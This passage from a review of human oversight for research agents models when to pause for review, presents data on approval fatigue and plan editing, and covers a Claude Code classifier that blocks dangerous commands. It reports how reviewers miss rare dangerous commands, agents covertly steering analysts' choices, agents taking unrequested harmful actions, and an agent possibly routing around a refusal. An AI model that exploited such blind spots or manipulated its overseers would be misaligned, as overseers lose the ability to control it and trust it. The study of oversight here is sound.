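An agent may reach a natural stopping point while the person overseeing it is busy with something else. Each of Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition experiments ended at a natural point for intervention, but a researcher could just as well have been in the middle of a paragraph or a lecture at that moment. A programmer who watches an agent edit the file they are both working on has some chance of reaching a stopping point when the agent does, but a scientist who started a run yesterday has almost none.

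One option is to hold a question for a limited time if the user is busy. Achloptas and Horvitz study such policies for alerts in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*. In Oasis, a program sending a notification specifies which size of boundary to wait for and the maximum wait. Iqbal and Bailey recommend a maximum of 190 seconds for the largest boundaries, based on how often these occurred in recordings of programming, document editing and image editing.

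A research agent can usually have a longer limit on how long it waits for an answer. If it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer, it loses almost no time by waiting. If it has to stand idle, every minute of waiting counts as time lost to the pause, and the limit should depend on what is at stake.

### A rule for when to pause

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a system can weigh the benefits of interrupting a user against the drawbacks. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for the email program Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz proposes choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each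 weighted by its probability.

Suppose first that the system can only act or do nothing. Acting brings a benefit B if the user wants the service and does harm H if they don't. With a probability p that they want it, acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is

p* = H / (H + B).

If B is 0.6 and H is 0.4, the system should act when p is above 0.4. An unwanted appointment does more harm to a user who is concentrating on something else. If this raises H to 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.6.

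Asking is less useful than doing the right thing immediately, but less harmful than doing the wrong thing. If a question brings a benefit of 0.4 to users who want the service and does harm of 0.1 to those who don't, then with the first values of B and H, the system should do nothing below a probability of 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.6, and act above 0.6. These numbers are invented, but LookOut used two thresholds like these and let users set them directly. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users wanted time to read it first.

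In a research run, the unknown is whether the agent has made an error, and the choice is between continuing and pausing for a person. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that there is an error at this point.
- d is the catch rate, the chance that the person notices the error if it is there.
- L is the loss avoided by catching the error now instead of later.
- c is the cost of pausing.

If the agent continues, the expected loss is p × L. If it pauses, the cost is c plus the loss from errors that the person misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that a pause pays when

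p × d × L > c.

L is easy to overestimate. If an automatic test will find a bug in five minutes, a person who finds it now saves only five minutes, however much damage the bug could have done without the test. It is also easy to underestimate the cost c, which includes the person's reading time, their resumption lag and any time the agent spends idle. It should also allow for mistaken objections, since a reviewer who rejects a good plan wastes work too.

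### Three pauses

The following cases are invented, but they show how differently the rule treats pauses that look alike on a screen.

| Pause | Chance of error (p) | Catch rate (d) | Loss avoided (L) | Expected saving | Cost of pause (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an experiment design | 0.3 | 0.7 | 12 hours | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Approval of a routine file change | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 hour | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
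| Approval of a rare, irreversible act | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 hours | 30 minutes | 1 minute |

The design review saves five times as much time as it takes. It would still break even if the reviewer caught only 14% of errors, the low rate that makes the file prompt a waste of time. It also remains worthwhile after adding 25 minutes of resumption lag, the top of the range from the field studies, which brings the total time to 55 minutes. But if the agent sits idle for two hours before the person looks at the plan, almost all of the benefit is lost. Such a delay is more likely when one person is responsible for many runs.

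The quality of the review matters about as much as the lag. If an interruption at a bad moment lowered the catch rate from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected saving would fall by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. So it looks sensible to wait a few minutes for the reviewer to finish their paragraph, even when the decision is important.

In the sea-temperature project, reviewing the first plan could have saved at most the nearly eight hours spent on the synthetic-data iteration. With L at eight hours and a catch rate of 0.7, a half-hour review would, on average, have saved more time than it took if the chance of a serious flaw was above 9%.

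For the routine file change, the prompt takes twice as much time as it saves, even if the person goes straight back to work. With one minute of resumption lag, it takes 14 times as much. Collecting 20 such changes into a single request would spread the lag over all of them, but the person would still spend 200 seconds reading to save an expected 100. Batching reduces the time lost to switching between tasks, but it doesn't make a check worthwhile if reading it takes longer than the time it saves.

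This verdict depends heavily on which file the agent is changing. Suppose it is a script that prepares the data for every later experiment, so an error would spoil 12 hours of work instead of one. The expected saving then rises to about 60 seconds, which makes the same ten-second prompt worthwhile. A system that prompts for every file change, or for none, treats both cases the same way.

The irreversible act is almost always harmless, so a person who approves it a hundred times will probably see nothing go wrong. The pause still saves, on average, 30 times as much time as it takes, and it would break even at an error rate of one in 30,000. Nobody can estimate such a small probability accurately, but with that margin a rough estimate is enough. An average measured in hours may even understate the case for pausing, because a laboratory that loses an irreplaceable sample can't recover it with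 the time it saved on other runs.

### How often to review a long run

The rule works for decisions that a designer can anticipate. Errors can also arise during long stretches of similar work, such as a series of experiments or calculations, where no single moment stands out as the time to check. The designer then has to choose how often a person should look. Engineers face much the same problem when they decide how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine fails, and a formula that John Young published in 1974 gives an approximate answer.

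Suppose that a person reviews the work every T hours, that each review costs c hours, and that errors occur at random with an average of M hours between them. Assume for now that a review catches every error. Per hour of the agent's work, the reviews cost c/T hours. An error happens on average halfway between two reviews and spoils the work from then until the next one, so it costs T/2 hours of rework. Since there are 1/M errors per hour, the total overhead is

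c/T + T/(2M).

Frequent reviews increase the first term and rare reviews increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives Young's rule:

T = √(2cM).

If a review takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes) and an error occurs every 10 hours, the best interval between reviews is √4, or two hours. In ten hours of work, the person spends one hour on five reviews and the agent spends one hour redoing work because of an error, for an overhead of 20%.

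Real reviewers miss things. With a catch rate of d, it takes an average of 1/d reviews to catch an error. The first comes T/2 hours after the error, on average, and each further one adds another T, so the expected rework per error is

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

The best interval becomes √(cM / (1/d − 1/2)). The table shows the results for different reviews, assuming an error every 10 hours.

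| Time per review | Catch rate | Best interval | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 100% | 2 hours | 20% |
| 12 minutes | 50% | 1 hour 9 minutes (1.15 hours) | 35% |
| 24 minutes | 90% | 2 hours 33 minutes | 31% |
| 12 minutes | 14% | 33 minutes | 73% |

A reviewer who misses half the errors has to check almost twice as often, and the overhead still rises from 20% to 35%. Longer reviews may be better. If a 24-minute review caught 90% of errors, the overhead would be slightly lower than with the quick reviews that catch half, and the person would be interrupted less than half as often. Whether doubling the time improves a review that much depends on the reviewer and on what the agent shows them.

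The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the time between errors is much longer than the time it takes to find them. Still, it shows why more frequent checks are a poor remedy for a reviewer's inattention. Checking every 33 minutes would, if anything, make a person less attentive.

Resumption lag adds to c. If each 12-minute review means the person needs another 12 minutes to get back to their own work, the best interval for a perfect reviewer grows from two hours to 2.8, and the overhead from 20% to 28%. Scheduling reviews at the person's own task boundaries avoids some of this lag, and shifting them to fit adds little overhead. With the original numbers, reviewing every three hours raises the overhead only to about 22%, and reviewing every hour or every four hours raises it to 25%. A researcher can therefore check a run before lunch and at the end of the day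 without losing much, as long as errors are about as rare as in this example.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that an error spoils all the work that follows until someone catches it. This is realistic for a mistake in data that every later experiment uses, but a wrong label in one figure spoils only that figure. If an error ruins a quarter of the later work, the best interval between reviews by a perfect reviewer doubles from two hours to four.

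The formula also values an hour of the agent's time and an hour of the person's time equally. Most laboratories would rather waste an hour of computing than an hour of a scientist's day. If the person's hour is worth ten of the agent's, a 12-minute review counts as two agent hours, and the best interval grows to 6.3 hours. The agent's time is worth more, and the best interval is shorter, if the agent occupies an expensive instrument or uses up material that the laboratory can't replace.

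The formula for imperfect reviewers also assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching an error, but a person who has overlooked a problem once may overlook it again for the same reason. In the catalyst study, reviewing only the energies, even hourly, would not have revealed the mismatch in formate density. Such an error will remain until someone changes what the reviews show or another check finds it.

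Finally, errors in research don't occur at a steady rate. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong mainly when they chose which ideas to test and which to drop. Reviews at regular intervals would have caught these mistakes half an interval late on average. If a designer can foresee such a decision, it is better to pause the agent there and keep regular reviews for the long stretches between decisions.

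## Do people catch errors when asked to approve?

People miss most of the unsafe requests when these are rare among routine ones. They catch more when unsafe requests are common and the prompt describes what the action would do, but even in the most successful experiment they approved about a quarter of them. Most of this evidence is about permission prompts for single actions, with much less about scientific decisions.

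### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code is a programming agent that, in its manual mode, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests. Its alternative, auto mode, uses a second model, the classifier, to review actions in the user's place and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

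*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers were counted as catching it if they did not approve it, and they did not have to explain what was wrong with it.

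In the study, 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command. Some accounts give 1,053 as the number of testers and others as the number of commands, and both are correct. Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two was right, so readers can calculate how often both were right and how often neither was.

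| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person reviewing whatever the classifier let through would have added very little. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

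About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The drop could be due to fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the two groups, because each tester contributed only one observation. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected every request would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one late in a session. When Anthropic tested the classifier in March, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones.

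### Objections and other experiments

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. It has not published the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The testers' experience is also unclear. They are described as "professional testers" in the text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who rarely uses a command line might read a destructive command carefully and still not know what it does.

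The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A researcher who could lose the only copy of a dataset would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for people who own the work. Anthropic partly addresses this with data from real projects. Among sessions from May and June that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce a gap even if they reviewed well.

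Nobody seems to have repeated the study independently. Willison, who blogs about software, accepts its main point because he considers confirmation fatigue real. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Two smaller experiments by other researchers found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The group blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each action.

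Some approvals Yan counts as failures may have been reasonable choices. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the approval prompt showed. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

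Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the approval prompt, with 20 people per version. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people who saw it approved 24.2%.

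| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | What the reviewer saw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | one per session | the command | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | a description in plain language | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | a short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 20 | 6 of 12 | the combined effect and the evidence for it | 75.8% |

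Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from giving people more information. The further gain from the log to the connected statement could easily be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, with an interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The extra information also took time to read, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the connected statement, compared with 16 seconds with the plain prompt.

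The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate one cause. But bad requests were far more common in the two smaller experiments, and this alone could explain much of the gap.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People who search for something tend to miss it more often when it is rarely there. Boredom is one reason, but even a reviewer who never tires has grounds to let rare errors through. Suppose a reviewer scores each request by how dangerous it seems. Harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects every request that scores above a cut-off.

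If half of the requests are dangerous, a cut-off of 1 produces the fewest wrong decisions. The reviewer then catches 84% of the dangerous requests and rejects 16% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, the same cut-off would reject about 19 harmless requests for every dangerous one it caught. The cut-off with the fewest wrong decisions is now

1 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 3.3,

and the reviewer catches only 10% of the dangerous requests. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart has not changed.

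This reviewer treats a missed danger and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a needless rejection, the best cut-off would return to 1 and the catch rate to 84%. The owner of valuable data has a reason to be this strict, while a paid tester has much less of one. But a reviewer this strict also stops about one harmless request in six, which would make a long run very slow.

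Better information can raise the catch rate without an equal rise in rejections of harmless requests, because it makes dangerous requests easier to distinguish. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the catch rate was 31 percentage points higher with the fullest prompt than with the plainest, while rejections of harmless requests were only six points higher. People were better at judging requests with the fullest prompt, and also somewhat stricter.

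When automation usually works, people stop looking for errors. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia explains that after an AI system has worked reliably for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result. They may then overlook a problem or follow the system's recommendation despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Hossain and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), warn that a summary people cannot verify invites this kind of reliance, so they link each stated consequence to the recorded events behind it.

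An agent's recommendation can also sway experienced researchers. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a press report on an Anthropic study, describes 50 analysts who used Claude Code to decide whether a fictional advisory programme for farms should continue. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the study's researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, selected at random. The analysts picked the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence.

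Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against the preference they had expressed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the experiment did not test whether people would resist a bad option. Still, a scientist's approval of an agent's method is weak evidence that the scientist would have chosen it independently.

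### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company concludes that many people approve commands by reflex. The approval rate is weaker evidence for this than the company's experiment, because most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. Suppose ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects all ten, plus 20 others for unrelated reasons, would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who rejects one dangerous command and 29 harmless ones.

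Plans also give people more to disagree with than small actions do, such as listing the files in a folder. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it only to change one step, which wastes little work because the agent has not yet carried out the plan. The 39% therefore does not measure how often users catch errors. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans had real flaws or how many flawed plans users accepted.

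The contrast fits what developers say about their own habits, since many who review an agent's code carefully are evidently less careful with its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, which is not a significant difference.

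When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of the developers chose a misunderstanding of the task or a wrong direction, 54% chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. People can see an agent's direction and approach in a plan, but usually not in a permission prompt.

People may also overestimate how well they read prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said close reading defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

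Careful reading does not help much if the approval prompt does not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command is short and looks routine, but the person who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains. Research agents constantly run their own scripts, so their users are likely to face this problem often.

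### Which requests should still reach a person?

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Users already cut down on prompts themselves, sometimes unsafely. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and files, 105 of which involved human review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

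*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe, because a tired reviewer approves the dangerous one along with the rest. Suppose a filter forwards so few requests that the reviewer keeps the 17% catch rate seen early in Anthropic's experiment, instead of falling to 5%. The filter could then forward only about 30% of the dangerous requests, and the reviewer would still catch as many as one who sees every request and catches 5%. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline.

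Reducing the number of prompts may help less in short sessions. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the required actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that judged all 18 actions. Eighteen decisions are probably too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This also reduced the number of prompts, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions. Its members set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions when the system asked. They may have assumed that a request that had passed through their own rules was acceptable, although Yan's experiment cannot confirm this.

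An isolated workspace can make many approval prompts unnecessary by limiting what a mistake can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems, including OpenAI's Codex, that automatically approve operations inside such a workspace and ask only when an action would cross its boundary. Willison also prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. But Anthropic pointed out in March that each new capability needs configuration and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A research agent that downloads datasets and submits jobs to a shared cluster would need several exceptions to the isolation.

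Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people can correct a mistake after they see its result. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the project without a classifier check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. A laboratory could treat analysis scripts the same way, keep raw data read-only, and move deleted results to a holding folder. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time, since restoring a data-preparation script does not fix experiments already run with the faulty version.

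Human approval is most useful for actions that people cannot undo or that affect others, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, using up a sample, spending money or sending a message. People are unreliable at checking these actions too, but even a poor check can be worth the time it takes. In the earlier example of a rare, irreversible act, a one-minute pause still saves three minutes on average if people catch only 5% of errors.

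Some users of auto mode already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose as examples. At one of them, the software company Gusto, an engineer checks every action by hand when the agent works on production systems. At another, Garner Health, a manager stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

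For these few requests, the prompt should state what will change, who will receive it and whether anyone can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that people also be able to say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try to reach the same end another way. A clear statement of consequences does not always help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the connected statement, the same number as with the log.

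## How do plan review and shared editing work?

In plan review, a person reads and edits the steps an agent intends to take before it carries them out. Corrections take little effort at this point, and people who can edit a plan feel more in control of the work. But experiments haven't shown that editing reliably improves the results, partly because people overlook flaws in plans that look sensible. The value of plan review therefore depends largely on what the plan contains and whether the agent returns it for review when something important changes.

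### A plan inside the project document

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that puts the agent's plan in the document where a researcher already keeps project notes. Before building it, they interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

Suppose a researcher has written a question in a document about how AI agents could ask people for feedback. When she highlights it, the agent proposes several plans, using the rest of the document as context. She picks one, and it appears below the question as a list of steps. She can rewrite, delete and add steps as in any other list, and a switch beside each step assigns it to her or to the agent. She might let the agent search for papers but choose the starting papers herself.

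If the user changes a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those later steps. For example, a step that looks for papers similar to a given set is useless if the step before it now produces a list of authors instead of papers.

The agent then works through the plan and waits whenever it reaches a step assigned to her. Such a step works like a gate, except that the researcher decides where to put it. She can also correct the result of any step. For example, after a paper search, she can remove irrelevant papers and add some that the agent missed, and the later steps use the corrected list.

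Cocoa borrows this way of working from computational notebooks, in which data scientists divide a program into short blocks of code called cells. They can run one cell, look at the result, change the code and run it again, or run the whole notebook at once. In Cocoa, plan steps take the place of cells. The researcher can run them one at a time, or press "Run all" and let the agent continue until it reaches the end or a step assigned to her.

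Running one step at a time keeps an early error from spreading. One participant in the lab study checked the first results before continuing, because correcting them later would have meant rerunning everything that followed. Another preferred to run the whole plan and read the first results while the agent worked on the rest. That is reasonable for a one-minute literature search, but less so for an overnight experiment.

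### Sixteen researchers and a chat window

In the lab study, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields each used Cocoa and a chat assistant to work on open questions from their own projects. Both systems used the same agent, based on GPT-4o, and the same literature search tools. The 90-minute sessions took place in late 2024.

Participants rated how easily they could steer each system towards something helpful, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and the chat assistant 3 (p = 0.005). Nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat assistant. Median ratings for ease of use were 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, and for general usefulness they were 3.5 for both, with no significant difference on either measure. Because the study had only 16 participants, the ease-of-use result is weak evidence that Cocoa's extra controls are no harder to use.

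In Cocoa, participants spent 33.6% of their time passively inspecting results, compared with 54.1% in the chat condition. They spent 15.2% of their time in Cocoa correcting results or doing steps themselves, and 3.1% of their time in the chat condition asking the assistant for corrections. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active involvement. But people also find mistakes by reading, so less reading is not necessarily an improvement.

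The plans contained 86 completed steps, of which participants edited 28 (32.6%, misprinted as 36.5% in the paper's table) and reassigned 15. A typical step returned about 13 items, such as papers or topics, and participants deleted about two of them. The researchers didn't check which items deserved deletion, so it's unclear whether participants deleted so few because most items were good or because they missed some bad ones.

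Most participants assigned every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because they had little time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments. One chose the broad themes of a literature review and then asked the agent for ways to connect them. Another kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea.

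The seven volunteers found Cocoa most useful for literature work and early planning, but they already knew the system and had no other system to compare it with during the week. Neither study measured the quality of the research, for example by grading the literature summaries or checking whether the project ideas succeeded. The agent couldn't run code, so it carried out no computational experiments. Cocoa also differed from the chat assistant in several ways, so its better score for steering could come from editing the plan, correcting results, running single steps or some combination of these.

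### Do people improve the plans they edit?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but the rejection rate doesn't measure whether people's changes improve a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight and setting an alarm. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could not. In both groups, some people could supervise the agent's actions one by one, while the others had to accept whatever it did.

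Three of the six plans had flaws. Editing slightly lowered the average quality, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. All three correct plans became worse, and only one of the flawed plans improved. In that task, the user wanted to make two currency trades, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan completed both trades. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% succeeded, even though a tutorial had explained the rule.

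Part of the damage probably came from such formatting rules, which a scientist reading a plan written in ordinary language wouldn't have to follow. The participants also weren't experts checking work in their own field. The result still shows that people editing a plan can introduce errors as well as remove them.

Neatly written plans were also easy to trust. Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result, and those who could edit were no better at judging the plans. However, the scoring was rather strict, since trusting a plan for paying a credit-card bill counted as a mistake even though the agent completed that task correctly in 78% of its fully automatic runs.

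Supervising the agent's actions helped significantly in only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and a plan review would have come too early to catch that. Supervision couldn't fix the currency trades, because the plan was missing a step and nobody could add it once the agent had started.

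### One step at a time or the whole plan first?

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested three interfaces built on GPT-4 Turbo. The eighteen participants regularly analysed data, which made them closer to the users of a research agent. The stepwise interface divided an analysis into small parts and showed the agent's assumptions and code for one part at a time. The phasewise interface showed all the assumptions first, then the full plan, then all the code. The third interface was a chat assistant that produced a complete solution immediately.

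People could edit the agent's assumptions directly in the stepwise and phasewise interfaces. In one task, the agent had to find popular Korean dramas that belonged to a single genre, but it treated "Unknown" as a genre. A participant using the phasewise interface noticed the label in a summary of the data and corrected the assumption before the agent wrote any code.

Participants felt more in control with both of these interfaces than with chat, and found it easier to check the agent's work and fix its mistakes, but their performance didn't differ significantly. Successful tasks took about nine minutes with chat, ten with the stepwise interface and eleven with the phasewise one. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished while errors remained. Chat users then needed 13 hints from the researchers, phasewise users 10 and stepwise users 8. Users of the more structured interfaces thus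 needed fewer hints, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. People may overlook more errors in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent always got wrong and told participants that finding the errors was their job.

The phasewise interface showed so much at once that people felt more overwhelmed than with chat. The stepwise interface was easier to take in, but several participants disliked not knowing what came next, and people could commit to an early choice without seeing its consequences. A short outline of the whole plan, with details for the current step, would address both complaints, and Cocoa comes fairly close to this.

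Some participants wanted to see a result before they reviewed anything. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting the agent attempt the whole task first, and He and colleagues propose a trial run that people inspect before deciding whether to step in. This approach suits a quick calculation, but not an experiment that uses up a rare sample.

### What should the reviewer see?

A plan that lists only actions, such as "clean the data, train the model, compare the results", gives a reviewer little to question. In the drama task, counting genres was a sensible step, but the unstated assumption that every label was a genre was wrong. A research plan should therefore state its assumptions, comparisons, budget and stopping rule, and what each possible outcome would mean.

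In the following invented plan, an agent tests whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model more accurate.

| Part of the plan | What the agent proposes | What a reviewer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Documents that share 80% of their wording are duplicates, and the training data contains none of the test questions | Nobody has checked the training data for test questions |
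| Comparisons | Train five models without duplicates, five without the same number of random documents, and five on all the data | The random removals are essential, because having less data could itself change accuracy |
| Budget | 15 training runs of 40 minutes, ten hours in total | The computer is available for only eight hours |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 15 runs unless the software fails | The agent can't stop just because the first results look good |
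| Meaning of outcomes | A gain of at least one percentage point over random removal leads to a larger test; a smaller gain ends work on the 80% rule | A small gain wouldn't show that removing duplicates never helps |

The false claim in the catalyst study came from an unfair comparison. In AutoResearchClaw, early input cut a design that was too large for the budget. Stating in advance what failure would mean might have kept one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents from drawing a sweeping negative conclusion.

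A stopping rule matters because an agent can check its results repeatedly. If it tests for an effect after each of five equal batches of data and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, it will report an effect about 14% of the time when there is none. Changing the measure of success is also risky. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at that level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

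Researchers in psychology and medicine guard against this with preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for experiments in which AI agents are the participants, and lists optional stopping, outcome switching and selective reporting among the risks. An agent that runs experiments itself could do the same things, and it can try many analyses with little effort.

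A reviewable plan also has to be short. Some participants in He and colleagues' study found even plans for everyday tasks too detailed. The experiments on plan editing didn't compare plans with and without these five parts, so it's unknown how much including them would raise the catch rate.

### Fixing definitions before seeing the results

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how a research team can use such a plan. Their agent, which used ChatGPT and Codex, reproduced a published simulation of Higgs boson decays at a future particle collider. The main result was I₃, a number physicists calculate from the directions of four muons (heavier relatives of the electron) to test for quantum correlations.

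Before simulating anything, the agent had to read the original paper, work out what the analysis required and record anything the paper left unspecified, rather than fill the gaps without saying so. Researchers then authorised the next stages one at a time, from small tests to the full simulation. Before evaluating the full results, they approved a fixed definition of I₃, the order in which the analysis would select events, the thresholds, the random seeds and the method for estimating uncertainty. They formally compared their results with the published ones only after approving these choices. All four values agreed to within 2%, and the researchers didn't adjust the analysis afterwards to bring them closer.

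An early test shows how much the definitions mattered. The analysis keeps only isolated muons, those with little other activity around them. In a sample of 1,000 simulated events, this requirement appeared to shift I₃ by 0.661. Under the final definitions, the shift in the same sample was 0.235 (95% interval −0.310 to 0.767), and in the full simulation of 200,000 events it was 0.043. Someone who chose the sample and definitions after seeing the results could have reported an effect 15 times as large as the one in the full simulation.

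Although the definitions were fixed, the agent could test explanations for the shift in separate copies of the analysis, without changing the approved files. It first measured each muon's distance from the nearest jet, a spray of particles. But 37.5% of the muons were at zero distance, because the list of jets included the muons themselves. The agent switched to the distance from the two quarks that produce the jets. Only 8.6% of the muons closest to a quark passed the isolation test, compared with 97% to 98% of those far away. If the plan had fixed every detail of the investigation, the agent would have had to keep using the faulty measure.

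Gao and colleagues told the agent not to use the published values as targets, but nothing prevented it from looking them up. Of the 200 random seeds in the full simulation, 20 had also been used during development, so it wasn't a fully independent test. The researchers didn't record how much time people spent on the project, so it's unknown how much time the approvals took.

### When an approved plan goes stale

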